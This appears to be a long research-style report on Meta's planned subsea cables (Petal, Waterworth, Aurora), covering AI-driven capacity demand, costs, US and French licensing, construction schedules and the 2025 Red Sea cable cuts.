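Meta's claim to the first petabit cable applies only to cables that cross an ocean, so it doesn't cover IOEMA-1 and Artemis, which are regional. Artemis may not reach a petabit. Its minimum of 24 fiber pairs at 30 Tbps each would carry 720 Tbps, and it would need 34 pairs at that rate to carry a petabit.

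Telecompaper's broader claim, that Petal will be the first commercial petabit subsea cable anywhere, is less certain. IOEMA-1 would be first if it opened in early 2029 with a full petabit and Petal opened later that year. Both dates could slip. For example, Lightwave's *Meta’s Anjana submarine cable to land at DC BLOX South Carolina* gave 2024 as Anjana's expected opening date, but the cable did not get US permission to start service until December 2025.

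## Project Waterworth: how much ocean capacity AI needs

Meta gives AI as a main reason for Project Waterworth, its largest subsea project, but does not mention AI in its news post on Petal. The amount of AI traffic that crosses oceans matters for both projects because it affects how soon a cable of Petal's size would fill.

Meta announced Waterworth in February 2025. The company plans to lay more than 50,000 km of cable, longer than the Earth's circumference, with 24 fiber pairs and landings on five continents, including in the United States, Brazil, South Africa and India. It plans to lay much of the cable in deep water, down to 7,000 m, where ship anchors can't reach it. Waterworth's expected capacity of about 0.4 Pbps is less than half of Petal's.

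The technology news site TechCrunch reported on the project before Meta confirmed it. IEEE ComSoc's summary of that report describes a W-shaped route from the US east coast to India via South Africa, then to the US west coast via Australia. An analyst quoted in the summary thought Meta might build the system in segments because cable ships were booked for several years ahead.

### Waterworth's status and reported cost

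The research firm TeleGeography noted in *The State of the Network* (2026) that Meta had not yet published detailed landings or routing for Project Waterworth. In India, Meta has chosen Mumbai and Visakhapatnam as landing sites and hired Sify Technologies as its landing partner for $5 million, according to Wire & Cable India's *Meta Selects Mumbai & Visakhapatnam As Landing Sites* (2025).

The Australian part is at an earlier stage. iTnews' *Vocus positions for role in Meta's Project Waterworth* reports that the carrier Vocus has applied to survey about 5,360 km of seabed from Darwin through the Torres Strait toward the Pacific, with two branches to Queensland. Vocus declined to say whether it was working with Meta, but its application records a meeting at which both companies presented Waterworth to Australian officials, "inclusive of" the Vocus cable. The survey was planned to take six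 months.

Meta's announcement gave no opening date. *Project Waterworth* (2025), a brief from the Indian exam-preparation company Drishti IAS, gives 2030, citing the Economic Times. That schedule looks tight for a section of cable that still needs a seabed survey.

Meta has not disclosed Waterworth's cost beyond calling it a "multi-billion dollar" investment. *Meta is building one of the world's biggest undersea cable networks* (LaForge, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that it could exceed $10 billion. For 50,000 km, that comes to $200,000 per kilometer. In *Forecasting the Next 10 Years of Submarine Cable Investment and Kilometers*, Mauldin (2026) of TeleGeography expects the world to spend an average of $5 billion a year on new cables from 2026 to 2035 and to lay about 1,010,000 km in total. That is about $50,000 per kilometer, at which rate Waterworth would cost $2.5 billion. The spending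 and length forecasts may not cover exactly the same cables, and deep water, long branches and scarce ships could all make Waterworth more expensive than average. Still, a price four times the average suggests that the $10 billion either covers more than the cable itself or is too high.

LaForge, citing TeleGeography, calls Waterworth the third cable that Meta will own alone. Meta already owned all of Anjana when Engadget's *Meta confirms it's building its own subsea cable* called Waterworth the first. Lehdonvirta and Mikelsaar of the Oxford Internet Institute expect Waterworth to carry mainly Meta's own traffic.

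Meta would probably struggle to sell much of the capacity anyway. Nico Roehrich, who directs the company's network investments in the Asia-Pacific region, discussed the project in January 2026 at PTC, an annual telecommunications conference in Hawaii. Blackman reports in *Master and commander* that Roehrich said permits strongly influenced the route, which costs more than a traditional one, and assumed that buyers would have no interest "because the latency is so high". If the leg from the US east coast to India makes up half of the 50,000 km, a signal takes about 250 milliseconds to go there and back, compared with 70 on Petal.

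Roehrich called the cable insurance and wondered whether it would ever prove worthwhile. In its announcement, Meta instead linked the three new ocean corridors to the connectivity "needed to drive AI innovation around the world". AI may be why Meta wants more capacity, but permits and the wish for separate paths explain the roundabout route.

### What Meta says Petal is for

In its news post on Petal, Meta writes about WhatsApp messages, breaking news and demand for digital services. Rivera Hartling and colleagues justify the cable by citing rising "demand for communications and reliable connectivity" in Europe. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Transatlantic capacity, Euro datacentres, T-Mobile US & Jio* quotes the joint statement with NEC and Sumitomo Electric, which also refers to growing communication traffic and describes the Atlantic route as a link between major digital hubs.

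Meta may still intend Petal for AI. The company mentioned AI in passing when it wrote about other cables in late 2025. In *Introducing the Candle Subsea Cable* (2025), Meta lists AI alongside the "products" and "services" that its Asian cables will deliver, and in *Connecting Africa and the World* (2025), it expects the 2Africa cable to speed up AI adoption. Once a cable is in service, AI shares the same fibers with those other products and services. LaForge connects Petal with Muse, the AI agent that Meta launched two weeks before announcing the cable, though this is the reporter's interpretation, not Meta's.

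### The case that AI needs more ocean cables

Companies that build and sell cables report rapidly rising demand. At the same conference, Jim Fagan, chief executive of the cable operator EXA Infrastructure, said that EXA had carried four times as much Atlantic traffic in 2025 as in the previous three years combined. But Blackman (2026) points out in *Atlantic crossing* that EXA had also acquired three routes by buying Aqua Comms, so the figure overstates the growth on any one cable. Fagan also gave more direct evidence about AI. He said that financial firms that once wanted connections of 1 or 10 gigabits per second now ask for 100 or 400 because they are feeding their data into AI models.

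Roehrich said Meta had never imagined needing all six of the fiber pairs it had in production. Nigel Bayliff, who is responsible for Google's subsea networks, warned that seven of the 21 Atlantic cables will retire relatively soon, and said the answer was more cables. His argument about retiring cables doesn't depend on AI. A presentation by TeleGeography (2024) lists half a dozen Atlantic systems from 1998 to 2003, which have reached or are nearing the usual 25 years of service. Replacing them would matter more for the number of separate routes than for total capacity, because one modern cable can carry far more than several of that age.

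All these speakers have a stake in the subject. EXA, for example, sells capacity and has since announced its own 6,552 km cable from New Jersey to Somerset, England, due in late 2029, according to Telecompaper's *Exa announces new transatlantic cable between New Jersey, Somerset*.

New data centers also influence where cables go. Operators want sites with plenty of electricity, and Bayliff said it made sense to run cables to those sites because data centers cost so much more than cables. Visakhapatnam may be an example. Outlook Business' *Meta, Sify Technologies to Set Up Gigantic 500MW Data Centre in Vizag* relays a report that Sify will build a 500-megawatt data center near the city and lease it to Meta, which will also land Waterworth at Sify's station in the area.

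A company with data centers on several continents can move work among them. *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026) describes how Google already shifts computing jobs around the world according to where it has power and free machines. A job that moves to another continent may need its data there too, and companies also copy finished models to the regions where people use them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rely on the networks of larger companies, but they are building private networks between their most important data centers.

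Meta's backbone network connects its data centers worldwide, and growth forced the company to bring forward expansion plans from 2028 to 2024. Meta then began linking separate data centers so that their processors could work as one AI cluster. According to Meta, a single pair of these sites needs twice the capacity of the global backbone it had built over ten years. Each fiber pair between the sites carries 51.2 Tbps, so 20 pairs would match Petal's total capacity.

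However, these links are short and on land. Meta looked for sites within a limited distance of one another because delay between processors reduces a cluster's performance. Its initial connections are short enough not to need amplifier sites along the way, which become necessary beyond 150 km. The figure is good evidence that AI clusters exchange enormous amounts of data, but also that Meta avoids sending that data far.

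### Answers, models and training data

AI video could fill an ocean cable much more easily than chatbot text. Chatbots produce text in tokens, short pieces that average about four characters in English. At one byte per character, a 1,000-token answer takes up about 4 kilobytes. One second of video at 5 megabits per second takes up 625 kilobytes, as much as about 156 such answers.

Even an enormous number of answers needs little capacity. Suppose a billion people each received 100 of them a day, all from across an ocean:

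1,000,000,000 people × 100 answers × 32,000 bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 37 gigabits per second.

That is less than a twentieth of one of the 1,250 wavelengths that a fully lit Petal would carry each way. Busy hours and the extra data that apps send with each answer would raise the number severalfold without changing the conclusion. Most answers also don't have to cross an ocean. According to TeleGeography's *The Impact of AI on Submarine Cable Networks*, companies often train models where power is available but prefer to run them close to users. GLF's *Implications of a local internet*, an industry paper, likewise predicts that long-distance links will matter most where they connect large computing clusters or carry copies of data between them.

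AI traffic could be much heavier than the example suggests, because text uses the least capacity. A generated video uses as much capacity as any other video of the same quality, and an agent that processes a user's files or a camera feed may transfer far more data than it writes.

Models and training data are larger. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, occupies 2 terabytes if each parameter takes 2 bytes. That is 16 terabits, which would take 16 seconds to send at 1 Tbps. The table compares this with other transfers, including Common Crawl, a collection of web pages widely used for training, which TeleGeography puts at 405 terabytes. TeleGeography describes Meta's own data as "exabyte-scale", and an exabyte is a million terabytes.

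| Transfer | Size | Time at 1 Tbps | Time at Petal's full 1 Pbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer of 1,000 tokens | 4 kilobytes | 32 nanoseconds | 0.03 nanoseconds |
| One hour of video at 5 Mbps | 2.25 gigabytes | 18 milliseconds | 0.02 milliseconds |
| Trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | 16 seconds | 0.016 seconds |
| Common Crawl | 405 terabytes | 54 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| One exabyte | 1,000,000 terabytes | 93 days | 2.2 hours |

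The times exclude the 35-millisecond delay of the crossing. Copying models, even daily, takes little of a modern cable's capacity. Copying an exabyte takes far more, and a company that often moved that much data would have a use for hundreds of terabits per second. If it could spread the transfer over a month, though, one exabyte would need a steady 3.1 Tbps, about 0.3% of Petal's capacity.

### Why training rarely spans an ocean

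Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, and thousands of processors share the work of each step. How far apart the processors can be depends on how often they have to exchange results.

A very large model doesn't fit on one processor, so engineers split its layers among several, which then exchange partial results many times within a step. Suppose a model has 100 layers and its processors have to exchange results four times per layer. If half of the processors were on the other side of the Atlantic, each of these 400 exchanges would take at least one crossing:

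400 × 35 milliseconds = 14 seconds of waiting in every step.

The same exchanges would take 0.3 seconds over 150 km and about 2 milliseconds within a campus 1 km across. Petal's extra capacity would not shorten the wait, because a request and its reply would still take 70 milliseconds.

In a looser arrangement, each continent holds a complete copy of the model, trains it on different data and exchanges updates once per step. The delay then adds only 35 milliseconds per step, and capacity becomes the obstacle. At 2 bytes per parameter, each update for a trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send at 1 Tbps and 0.16 seconds at 100 Tbps. A large cable would help with this kind of training, but engineers could also exchange updates less often. Exchanging them once every 100 steps would reduce the average transmission time at 1 Tbps to the same 0.16 seconds per step,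 though the copies might diverge and learn less well.

Ciena, which sells terminal equipment to Meta, claims that high capacity and "ultra-low latency across continents" help companies train AI models. High capacity could plausibly help loosely connected sites, but the latency claim is implausible because terminals cannot make light cross an ocean faster. Meta's search for sites close together suggests that it prefers to avoid this delay for its largest clusters.

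### Atlantic demand and who uses it

The Atlantic is the busiest intercontinental route. TeleGeography's 2024 presentation puts its lit capacity at twice that of the Pacific route and three times that of the route between the United States and Latin America. In 2022, content providers accounted for 92% of the capacity in use across the Atlantic, according to TeleGeography's *Transport Networks Executive Summary* (2023). TeleGeography uses the term for a group that consists mainly of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

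*International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps* (Mauldin, 2025) reports that content providers used at least 80% of capacity on the Atlantic, Pacific and intra-Asian routes together at the end of 2024. Because this is a minimum for all three routes, it doesn't mean that the share on the Atlantic has fallen. Worldwide, content providers used 75% of international capacity in 2025. With shares this large, much of the ocean network depends on the plans of a few owners.

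Demand is growing quickly, but its growth rate has fallen during the AI boom. The capacity in use worldwide grew by 45% in 2020 and by 29% in 2024, when it passed 6.4 Pbps. Mauldin forecasts average growth of 24% a year from 2025 to 2035. A surge from AI would probably have raised the growth rate, and no surge is visible so far. But because the base is larger now, the 29% growth in 2024 added about 1.4 Pbps, more than twice the amount added in 2020.

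TeleGeography cannot separate AI from other traffic in its data. Its closest category is content providers, which includes the AI companies, and Mauldin expects use in that category to grow ninefold by 2035. All international use would grow 8.6-fold at 24% a year, so under this forecast, the networks most affected by AI would grow only slightly faster than the total. Mauldin warns against attributing the growth simply to AI, since video, social media and cloud services already need a lot of capacity and are still growing.

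One forecast, from the network operator Colt, does separate out AI, putting it at 8% of transatlantic capacity in 2025 and 30% by 2035. The numbers deserve little weight because Colt published them in a press release about new equipment and cited a list of general industry sources, not a particular study. They also imply less than they seem to. The table applies them to total Atlantic demand, set at 100 in 2025 and assumed to grow at Mauldin's global rate.

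| | 2025 | 2035 | Increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 8 | 258 | 250 | 33% |
| Other traffic | 92 | 602 | 510 | 67% |
| Total | 100 | 859 | 759 | 100% |

Even if AI traffic grew 32-fold, as in this example, other uses would account for two thirds of the new demand.

Ordinary growth could fill the existing cables by about the time Petal opens. *Building Tomorrow's Internet* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that use on major routes had only recently passed 50% of potential capacity. If use grew 24% a year from April 2026, it would reach 100% by mid-2029. This estimate applies a global growth rate to an average of several routes and leaves out other cables that will open in the meantime. It still shows that Meta could justify a large Atlantic cable for 2029 without any surge from AI. Brodsky attributes the current wave of construction to scarce capacity, the economics of ownership,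 separate routes, cheaper equipment per unit of traffic, and the replacement of old cables.

Fagan expects a shortage sooner, in late 2027, but he means a shortage of capacity that other companies can buy. He said hyperscalers used to offer a quarter to a third of the capacity on their new cables for sale, and now tend to keep all of it. Bayliff replied that six fiber pairs on each of Google's two newest Pacific cables had gone to commercial buyers. Small buyers can therefore face a shortage while the cables as a whole still have spare capacity.

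Long construction times also push owners toward bigger cables. Roehrich said that the standard time to build one had risen from 18 months to 48. Demand that grows by 24% a year increases 2.4-fold in four years, so a company has to order more than twice the capacity it needs now. He added that terminals are now so close to the Shannon limit that owners can no longer count on large upgrades later, which is why Meta builds "the fattest cables it can". *The AI Revolution and the Physical Internet* (Bryan, 2026) describes operators as building "just in case" a surge of traffic arrives. AI therefore affects how much capacity they build even before its traffic arrives, because it makes future demand harder to predict and running short more costly.

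### What a cable costs beside a data center

Cables are cheap compared with the rest of Meta's infrastructure. LaForge reports that Meta expects capital expenditures of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. The upper figure is about $400 million a day.

That is also about the price of a long subsea cable. Construction World's *Meta Picks Mumbai, Vizag for Global Subsea Cable Project* puts the cost of Google's Blue-Raman at $400 million. *What to Know About Transport Networks in 2026* (Miller, 2025) reports that about 15 cables, worth $3.2 billion in total, entered service in 2025. The average was $213 million, but that includes short cables. Mauldin's forecasts imply a cost of $50,000 per kilometer, so a 7,000 km cable would cost about $350 million.

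| | Cost | Compared with $145 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average cable that opened in 2025 | $213 million | 0.15% |
| 7,000 km at the forecast average | $350 million | 0.24% |
| Blue-Raman | $400 million | 0.28% |
| All new cables worldwide, average per year | $5 billion | 3.4% |
| Waterworth, as reported by TechCrunch | over $10 billion | 6.9%, but spread over several years |

Petal may cost more than an average cable of its length because its fiber is new and its repeaters hold twice as many amplifiers as Anjana's. Even $1 billion would be only 0.7% of one year's spending.

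Leasing the same capacity would be far more expensive. TeleGeography reports that a wavelength of 100 gigabits per second between Johannesburg and London cost $32,272 a month in late 2024, 5.9 times the price between London and New York. At the London–New York price of about $5,500, the 10,000 wavelengths in a petabit would cost $55 million a month. A $350 million cable would therefore earn back its construction cost in less than seven months if Meta used all of it, or in a little over five years if Meta used a tenth. The cable's design life is at least 25 years. This comparison leaves out terminals and maintenance, and a buyer of that size would get a discount, though there may be no seller with that much capacity. Still, it shows why a company with Meta's traffic prefers to own its cables, and why it can afford to build one before it knows how much of the capacity AI will need.

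## Aurora: from announcement to working cable

Meta can easily afford Petal, but opening it in 2029 also requires permits, factory time and ships. Aurora, Meta's planned cable between New Jersey and Denmark, is a good guide to these steps because it is about as long as Petal, has the same number of fiber pairs and has already entered the US licensing process.

*Meta Files Aurora Cable License for Denmark* (Butler, 2026) reports that Meta's subsidiary Edge Cable Holdings USA applied to the FCC for a license for Aurora on 17 August 2026. The cable would run 7,268 km from Manasquan, New Jersey, to Blaabjerg on the Danish west coast. It would have 24 fiber pairs carrying 20.7 Tbps each, for a total of about 497 Tbps. Meta asked the FCC to grant the license by November 2026 so that it could start service on 15 January 2028. The application was still pending in late August 2026.

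Aurora will use existing landing stations owned by NJFX in Manasquan and by the network operator Arelion in Blaabjerg. Havfrue already connects the same part of New Jersey with Blaabjerg, so the approaches to both shores are familiar. Petal is at an earlier stage, and Meta hasn't named a landing site in either country.

### Route survey and supply contract

Planning starts with charts of the seabed and records of existing cables, wrecks and fishing grounds. A survey ship then maps the chosen corridor with sonar and, in shallower water, samples the sediment to find out how deep a plow can bury the cable. The survey determines how much cable the owner needs, where it needs steel armor and where each repeater will lie. The factory builds the cable to these specifications, so changing the route after manufacturing begins can be expensive.

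The owner also signs a supply contract, often before all the permits arrive. Meta had already chosen NEC when it announced Petal. When NEC's contract for Anjana became public in 2021, Hardy noted that NEC and its subsidiary OCC had already qualified the system's main parts, the 24-pair cable and repeaters, that March. Qualification means testing a design until the supplier is confident that it will last on the seabed.

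### The US landing licence

A 1921 law requires anyone who lands or operates a subsea cable in the United States to have a licence from the FCC. The State Department also reviews applications, which takes ten days according to an FCC (2025) notice. Team Telecom, a committee of government agencies, conducts a longer review for risks to national security and law enforcement. Its initial review is supposed to take 120 days. The process often ends in a mitigation agreement, in which the owner accepts security conditions in return for the committee's consent.

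The FCC normally decides within 90 days of accepting an application that is not on its fast track, but it can take longer if the security agencies need more time, which they usually do. The file numbers in the FCC's *Cable Landing Licenses Granted since 2016* contain the filing dates, so the list shows how long each licence took.

| Cable | Applied | Licensed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marea | May 2016 | May 2017 | 11 months |
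| Havfrue | May 2018 | September 2019 | 16 months |
| Dunant | April 2019 | March 2020 | 11 months |
| Amitié | August 2020 | April 2021 | 8 months |
| Bifrost | December 2022 | January 2025 | 25 months |
| Anjana | April 2023 | still pending in May 2026 | over 36 months |
| Aurora | August 2026 | requested by November 2026 | about 3 months |

Every new transatlantic cable on the list took at least eight months to get its licence, so three months for Aurora would be a record. Aurora would get its licence in April 2027 at Amitié's pace, well before the planned opening, but at Bifrost's pace it would wait until September 2028, eight months after the planned opening.

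The longest reviews have involved cables to Europe as well as Asia. Bifrost lands in Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, but Anjana runs only from the United States to Spain, and an American company owns all of it. The FCC's *Non-Streamlined Submarine Cable Landing License Applications* (2023) records that the Department of Homeland Security asked for a security review of Anjana on 13 June 2023, eleven days after the FCC had invited comments on the application. The FCC then took Anjana off the fast track, and its licence was still pending almost three years later.

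Anjana opened anyway, after Meta signed a provisional security agreement with Team Telecom on 11 December 2025 and the FCC granted the cable a special temporary authority to start service five days later. The authority, which is weaker than a licence, lasted until 14 June 2026, and the FCC could change or cancel it without a hearing. According to the FCC's *Non-Streamlined Submarine Cable Landing License Applications Accepted For Filing* (2026), Meta applied in May to renew it.

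A temporary authority can also cover construction. In April 2026, the FCC (2026) let Meta build, connect and test the American part of ORCA, another of its cables, while Team Telecom was still reviewing the application from December 2024. Meta does this at its own risk, because the FCC can still refuse a licence. A slow review therefore need not delay construction, though it can keep a finished cable out of service.

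Regulatory review may have delayed Anjana's opening. The cable reached Spain in October 2024, 14 months before it received permission to carry traffic. The FCC approved it soon after the security agreement, which suggests that the agreement determined the opening date. Meta may also have needed some of those months for testing or equipment, so the review may not explain the whole delay.

### What the new rules require of Meta

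The FCC has revised its subsea cable rules twice since Meta applied to land Anjana. The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) is aimed mainly at companies controlled by a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia. The FCC presumes that such a company is unfit to hold a licence. This presumption does not affect Meta's eligibility, and Petal's suppliers are Japanese.

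Meta still has duties under these rules. According to the FCC, applicants must certify that they have cybersecurity and physical security plans, and must make commitments about equipment on its Covered List of products and services it considers a security risk. The order also bars licensees from leasing capacity or granting long-term fiber rights to companies controlled by a foreign adversary. Meta would have to check who controls a buyer before selling it any of Aurora's dark fiber.

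The second revision, released on 30 June 2026, extends licensing to the terminal equipment on shore. Mondaq's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing And National Security Requirements* explains that qualifying owners and operators of this equipment automatically receive a blanket licence and must then meet security and reporting requirements. Because Aurora is an open cable, several companies may run terminals on it, and each needs to qualify. The revision would change little for a cable with one owner and one set of terminals.

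The FCC is considering further conditions, and the trade association INCOMPAS (2026) objects to any that would make the cable's licensee "police" the other companies' compliance. The objection is reasonable, since Meta might have no access to equipment that a fiber buyer installs in its own racks. But the FCC has a reason to look at companies other than the cable's owner, because on an open cable the companies with the terminals control the traffic on their fibers.

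The same order could make licensing much faster. In June 2026, the FCC was sending every subsea cable application to Team Telecom. Under the new rules, an applicant that meets ten security standards is presumed not to need that review. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*, one way to meet the first standard is to hold a licence granted after 27 November 2020 that is conditional on a mitigation agreement. Edge Cable Holdings received its licence for Amitié in April 2021 and is a licensee of Bifrost. If either licence has such a condition, Meta could meet the first standard, but it would also have to meet the other nine.

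Meta may have applied for Aurora slightly too early to benefit from the order. The FCC (2026) published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 27 July, and most of it was to take effect 30 days later, nine days after Meta's application. The congressional watchdog GAO lists several sections that the FCC has delayed indefinitely. Meta's request for a licence by November would make more sense if the company expects an exemption, but the FCC could still refer the application. Meta will probably apply for Petal later, when more of the new process is in place.

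### French permits and Orange's role

In France, the cable's owner needs both permission to occupy the seabed and environmental approval. The Secrétariat général de la mer (2020), which coordinates French maritime policy for the prime minister, set out the procedures in an instruction to government departments. The state owns the seabed near the coast, so the cable's owner needs a concession to use it. Local authorities in the *département* handle the application. Environmental authorization follows a separate procedure. A 2013 decree governs cable routes farther out, on the continental shelf and in France's exclusive economic zone.

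The concession can involve a public inquiry, in which residents examine and comment on the plans. DEAL Martinique's *Installation d'un câble sous-marin de télécommunication reliant Cuba à la Martinique* (2022) is the file for one such inquiry, into a cable that Orange's marine subsidiary planned to land on a beach in Schœlcher. The cable could not reach the beach without the concession, although the concession covered only the small part of the route on seabed under French jurisdiction.

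French authorities also decide case by case whether a cable needs a full environmental assessment. This preliminary step took at least four months for CELIA, a telecommunications cable in the Caribbean. DEAL Guadeloupe (2026) issued its decision in June, citing expert opinions from January and February. A full assessment takes longer, because wildlife surveys often have to cover particular seasons.

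Orange's exact role in Petal is still open, but it might include the kinds of work Orange has done on other cables. For a planned cable between Réunion and South Africa, Orange is contributing landing expertise, space for equipment and land connections. For the Sea-Me-We 6 cable in Marseille, Orange worked with government departments and the region, and commissioned surveys of seagrass meadows and coral habitats near the route.

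The coast where Petal would land has different wildlife, but Orange knows the area from landing the Amitié cable at Le Porge. The Dunant cable also lands on the French Atlantic coast, at Saint-Hilaire-de-Riez. If Orange could reuse an existing landing station and route under the beach, Petal would need less construction on land. A new site would need a station, a route under the beach and dunes, and local consent for both.

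Neither the United States nor France appears to have published an application for Petal yet. This does not by itself suggest a problem, because Petal was announced less than three months ago, and Meta applied to land Anjana at least 16 months after NEC's contract for that cable became public.

### Manufacture, laying and testing

Sumitomo Electric has to draw and measure the fiber before NEC can build it into cable. Meanwhile, NEC assembles the repeaters and tests them under pressure. Workers join the cable sections and repeaters in the order in which they will lie on the seabed, then coil the whole line into tanks on a ship. OCC makes its cable in Japan, about 18,000 km from New Jersey by way of Panama. At 12 knots, a ship would need roughly five weeks to deliver it.

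Laying usually starts or ends with a shore landing. On 25 April 2024, a crew pulled the Anjana cable from the Atlantic into a manhole behind the beach, according to DC BLOX, which owns the Myrtle Beach landing station. In the manhole, the cable joined an underground fiber route to the station. In shallow water, a plow buries the cable to protect it from anchors and fishing gear. In deep water, the ship lets the cable sink to the seabed with enough slack to follow the slopes.

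A ship that lays 150 km of cable a day in deep water would need only 47 days for 7,000 km, but the whole job usually takes much longer because of weather, burial near the shores and the wait for ships. Data Center Dynamics' *DC Blox confirms Meta's Anjana cable will land at Myrtle Beach* reported that work at sea was due to begin in August 2023. Anjana landed in the United States eight months after that date and in Spain almost six months later, as Yadav (2024) reported.

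Engineers test the cable during laying so they can find a fault while the ship is still nearby. After the last joint, they measure every path from shore to shore and check the power supply, including whether one end can power the whole line. The owner then connects terminals and lights the first wavelengths. On Petal, engineers have to measure 48 two-way paths, twice as many as on Anjana, and also check the crosstalk in each fiber.

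### New fiber, new repeaters and scarce ships

Petal needs about 336,000 km of two-core fiber, at least nine times as much as Google's TPU cable if only TPU's branches use it. Five furnaces could draw that much in about 11 weeks, or 15 if a quarter of the fiber failed inspection, assuming each draws at a modest 10 meters a second, or 864 km a day. Keeping both cores in place and the losses low in every batch is harder. If many batches fell short, Sumitomo Electric would have to make more fiber, and NEC could not easily get the same product from another supplier.

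The repeaters, which Mediasat describes as a new design, are probably a greater risk to the schedule. Petal needs more than twice as many amplifiers as Anjana, and thousands of fan-in/fan-outs, which Anjana doesn't need. Suppliers can't test a part for 25 years, so they run samples at high temperature for months to speed up aging. If a sample fails late in the program, NEC may have to change the design and repeat the test.

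TPU reduces this risk because NEC has already connected two-core fiber to repeaters there, and the system works. But Petal's repeaters have to fit many amplifiers into each housing and run them on little power. Experience with TPU makes serious surprises in the fiber less likely, but it is weaker evidence that NEC can build the repeaters in quantity and on time.

Meta also has few other suppliers to turn to if NEC falls behind. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale in 2021, Alain Biston of the French manufacturer ASN named only two competitors that both make and lay long cables, SubCom and NEC. Neither ASN nor SubCom was selling two-core cable in 2025. If Meta switched to either, it would probably have to redesign Petal with new repeaters, repeat the testing and join the new supplier's queue.

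The shortage of cable ships that IEEE ComSoc reported in late 2024 affects the whole industry. Meta is adding to the demand, as Candle and Aurora are due in 2028 and it still has to lay Waterworth. NEC's plan to buy its own vessels could help if they are ready in time. A delay that causes a missed booking can grow longer, because the next free ship may arrive in the Atlantic winter, when storms often stop work near the shore.

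### Is 2029 realistic?

The record of similar cables is a reason for caution. The table compares an early target for each of three such cables with what happened later. NEC built Anjana and TPU. Medusa is a Mediterranean system with 24 fiber pairs in its segments, and Orange is landing it in Marseille.

| Cable | Early target | Later date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anjana | 2024 | permission to open in December 2025 | about a year or more |
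| TPU | May 2025 | opened in May 2026 | about a year |
| Medusa, Marseille to Bizerte | end of 2024 | expected in early 2026 | over a year |

ITPro's *Orange to land Medusa submarine cable in Marseille to boost Mediterranean connectivity* gives the early date for Medusa, and Orange's *Submarine cable networks* gives the later one. Three cables are a small sample, and their delays had different causes, but a one-year delay would move Petal to 2030. Petal also has to introduce two-core fiber along an entire ocean route, which none of the three had to do.

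Anjana was also slow, taking about four years from the announcement of NEC's contract to the first permission to carry traffic. Petal has 39 months from its announcement to the end of 2029. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Petal, because Meta may have signed with NEC well before September 2026. Pecci was still presenting three possible designs in the spring of 2025, so a decision that summer is plausible, and the 48 months that Roehrich called standard would then end in the summer of 2029. If Meta decided in early 2026, they would end in early 2030.

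The US license application will be a better indicator of Petal's opening date than the announcement. Marea took about 21 months from application to service, Anjana 32, Amitié 35 and TPU 36. To open by the end of 2029 at TPU's pace, Petal would need to apply around the end of 2026. At Marea's pace, it could apply as late as March 2028, but Marea had an easier licensing process and didn't use a new kind of fiber. Aurora's schedule allows 17 months, less than any of these cables took, which suggests that Meta either expects a much faster review or has set an optimistic date.

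Petal could open in late 2029 if Meta applies in early 2027, qualifies for the new exemption and has already booked a ship, and if NEC's repeaters pass their tests the first time. Each of these is plausible, but a 2029 opening needs nearly all of them, so 2030 looks more likely. The FCC's handling of Aurora will show whether the exemption saves time, probably before Petal's application has got very far.

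## The Red Sea cuts of 2025: what a larger cable puts at risk

An anchor or a fishing net may well damage Petal during its 25 years of service. The Red Sea cuts show how much the consequences depend on other cables and on access for repair ships. Four cables between Europe, the Middle East and Asia failed there in September 2025: SMW4, IMEWE, EIG and FALCON.

Kentik (2025), a company that monitors internet traffic, timed the failures by watching connections disappear. Yemen's largest network lost two of its international carriers at 22:32 UTC on 5 September, and networks in India and the United Arab Emirates lost theirs within the next 15 minutes. That timing fits a single ship crossing cables that lie close together, since a ship moving at 8 knots covers less than 4 km in 15 minutes.

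Experts also favored an anchor as the explanation. In an Associated Press (AP) story carried by Newsday, John Wrottesley of the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an association of cable owners, ship operators and manufacturers, said commercial shipping was the probable cause. Kentik's Doug Madory told the AP that the working assumption was that a commercial vessel had dragged its anchor across all four cables.

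The location of the cuts is less certain. The monitoring group NetBlocks, quoted by Fortune (2025), placed the first failures near Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, but neither the Saudi authorities nor the cable companies acknowledged this. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) discusses the cuts among the problems of the southern Red Sea off Yemen. The slow repairs fit a location off Yemen better, because a ship working off Jeddah, roughly 700 km away, would not normally need Yemeni permission.

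### How traffic got through

At least ten countries lost some of their international connections, but none went completely offline. Other large cables on the same route, including SMW5, AAE-1 and PEACE, kept working. Networks usually buy connections from several carriers, and when one path disappears, their routers automatically switch to another. The Emirati operator du, for example, lost two carriers, including Arelion, whose traffic fell to zero. In Yemen, part of the main network fell back on a satellite link.

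The new paths were often longer. Every 10,000 km of added fiber lengthens a round trip by about 100 milliseconds, and a busy path can add more delay. Kentik measured increased delays between Amazon's data centers in Mumbai and Frankfurt, Google's in Tel Aviv and Mumbai, and Microsoft's in Dublin and Mumbai. Some of these increases lasted for days.

Press coverage focused on Microsoft, which had published a warning to customers, although Kentik thought Microsoft's cloud might have been among the least affected. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025) reported that Microsoft rerouted its traffic to keep it flowing. Two days after the cuts, the company said it had resolved the problems, according to The Maritime Executive's *Subsea Cable Cuts in Red Sea Increase Data Delays* (2025). The cables were still months from repair.

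### Five months for three cables

Repair crews took five months to restore three of the four cables, and the last was still out of service in March 2026, according to Mauldin. A repair ship must stay in one place while it works, which makes it an easy target in a conflict. The blog post *Subsea Cable Updates For Africa In 2026* (2026) reports that the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had discussed with Oman a long-term exemption from missile attacks for repair ships, but the talks collapsed.

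A similar delay followed an accident in early 2024, when a ship damaged by a Houthi attack dragged its anchor across three cables. Repairs took six months, and TechCentral reported at the time that cable operators had to negotiate with both factions governing Yemen. One of the three cables, EIG, failed again in 2025.

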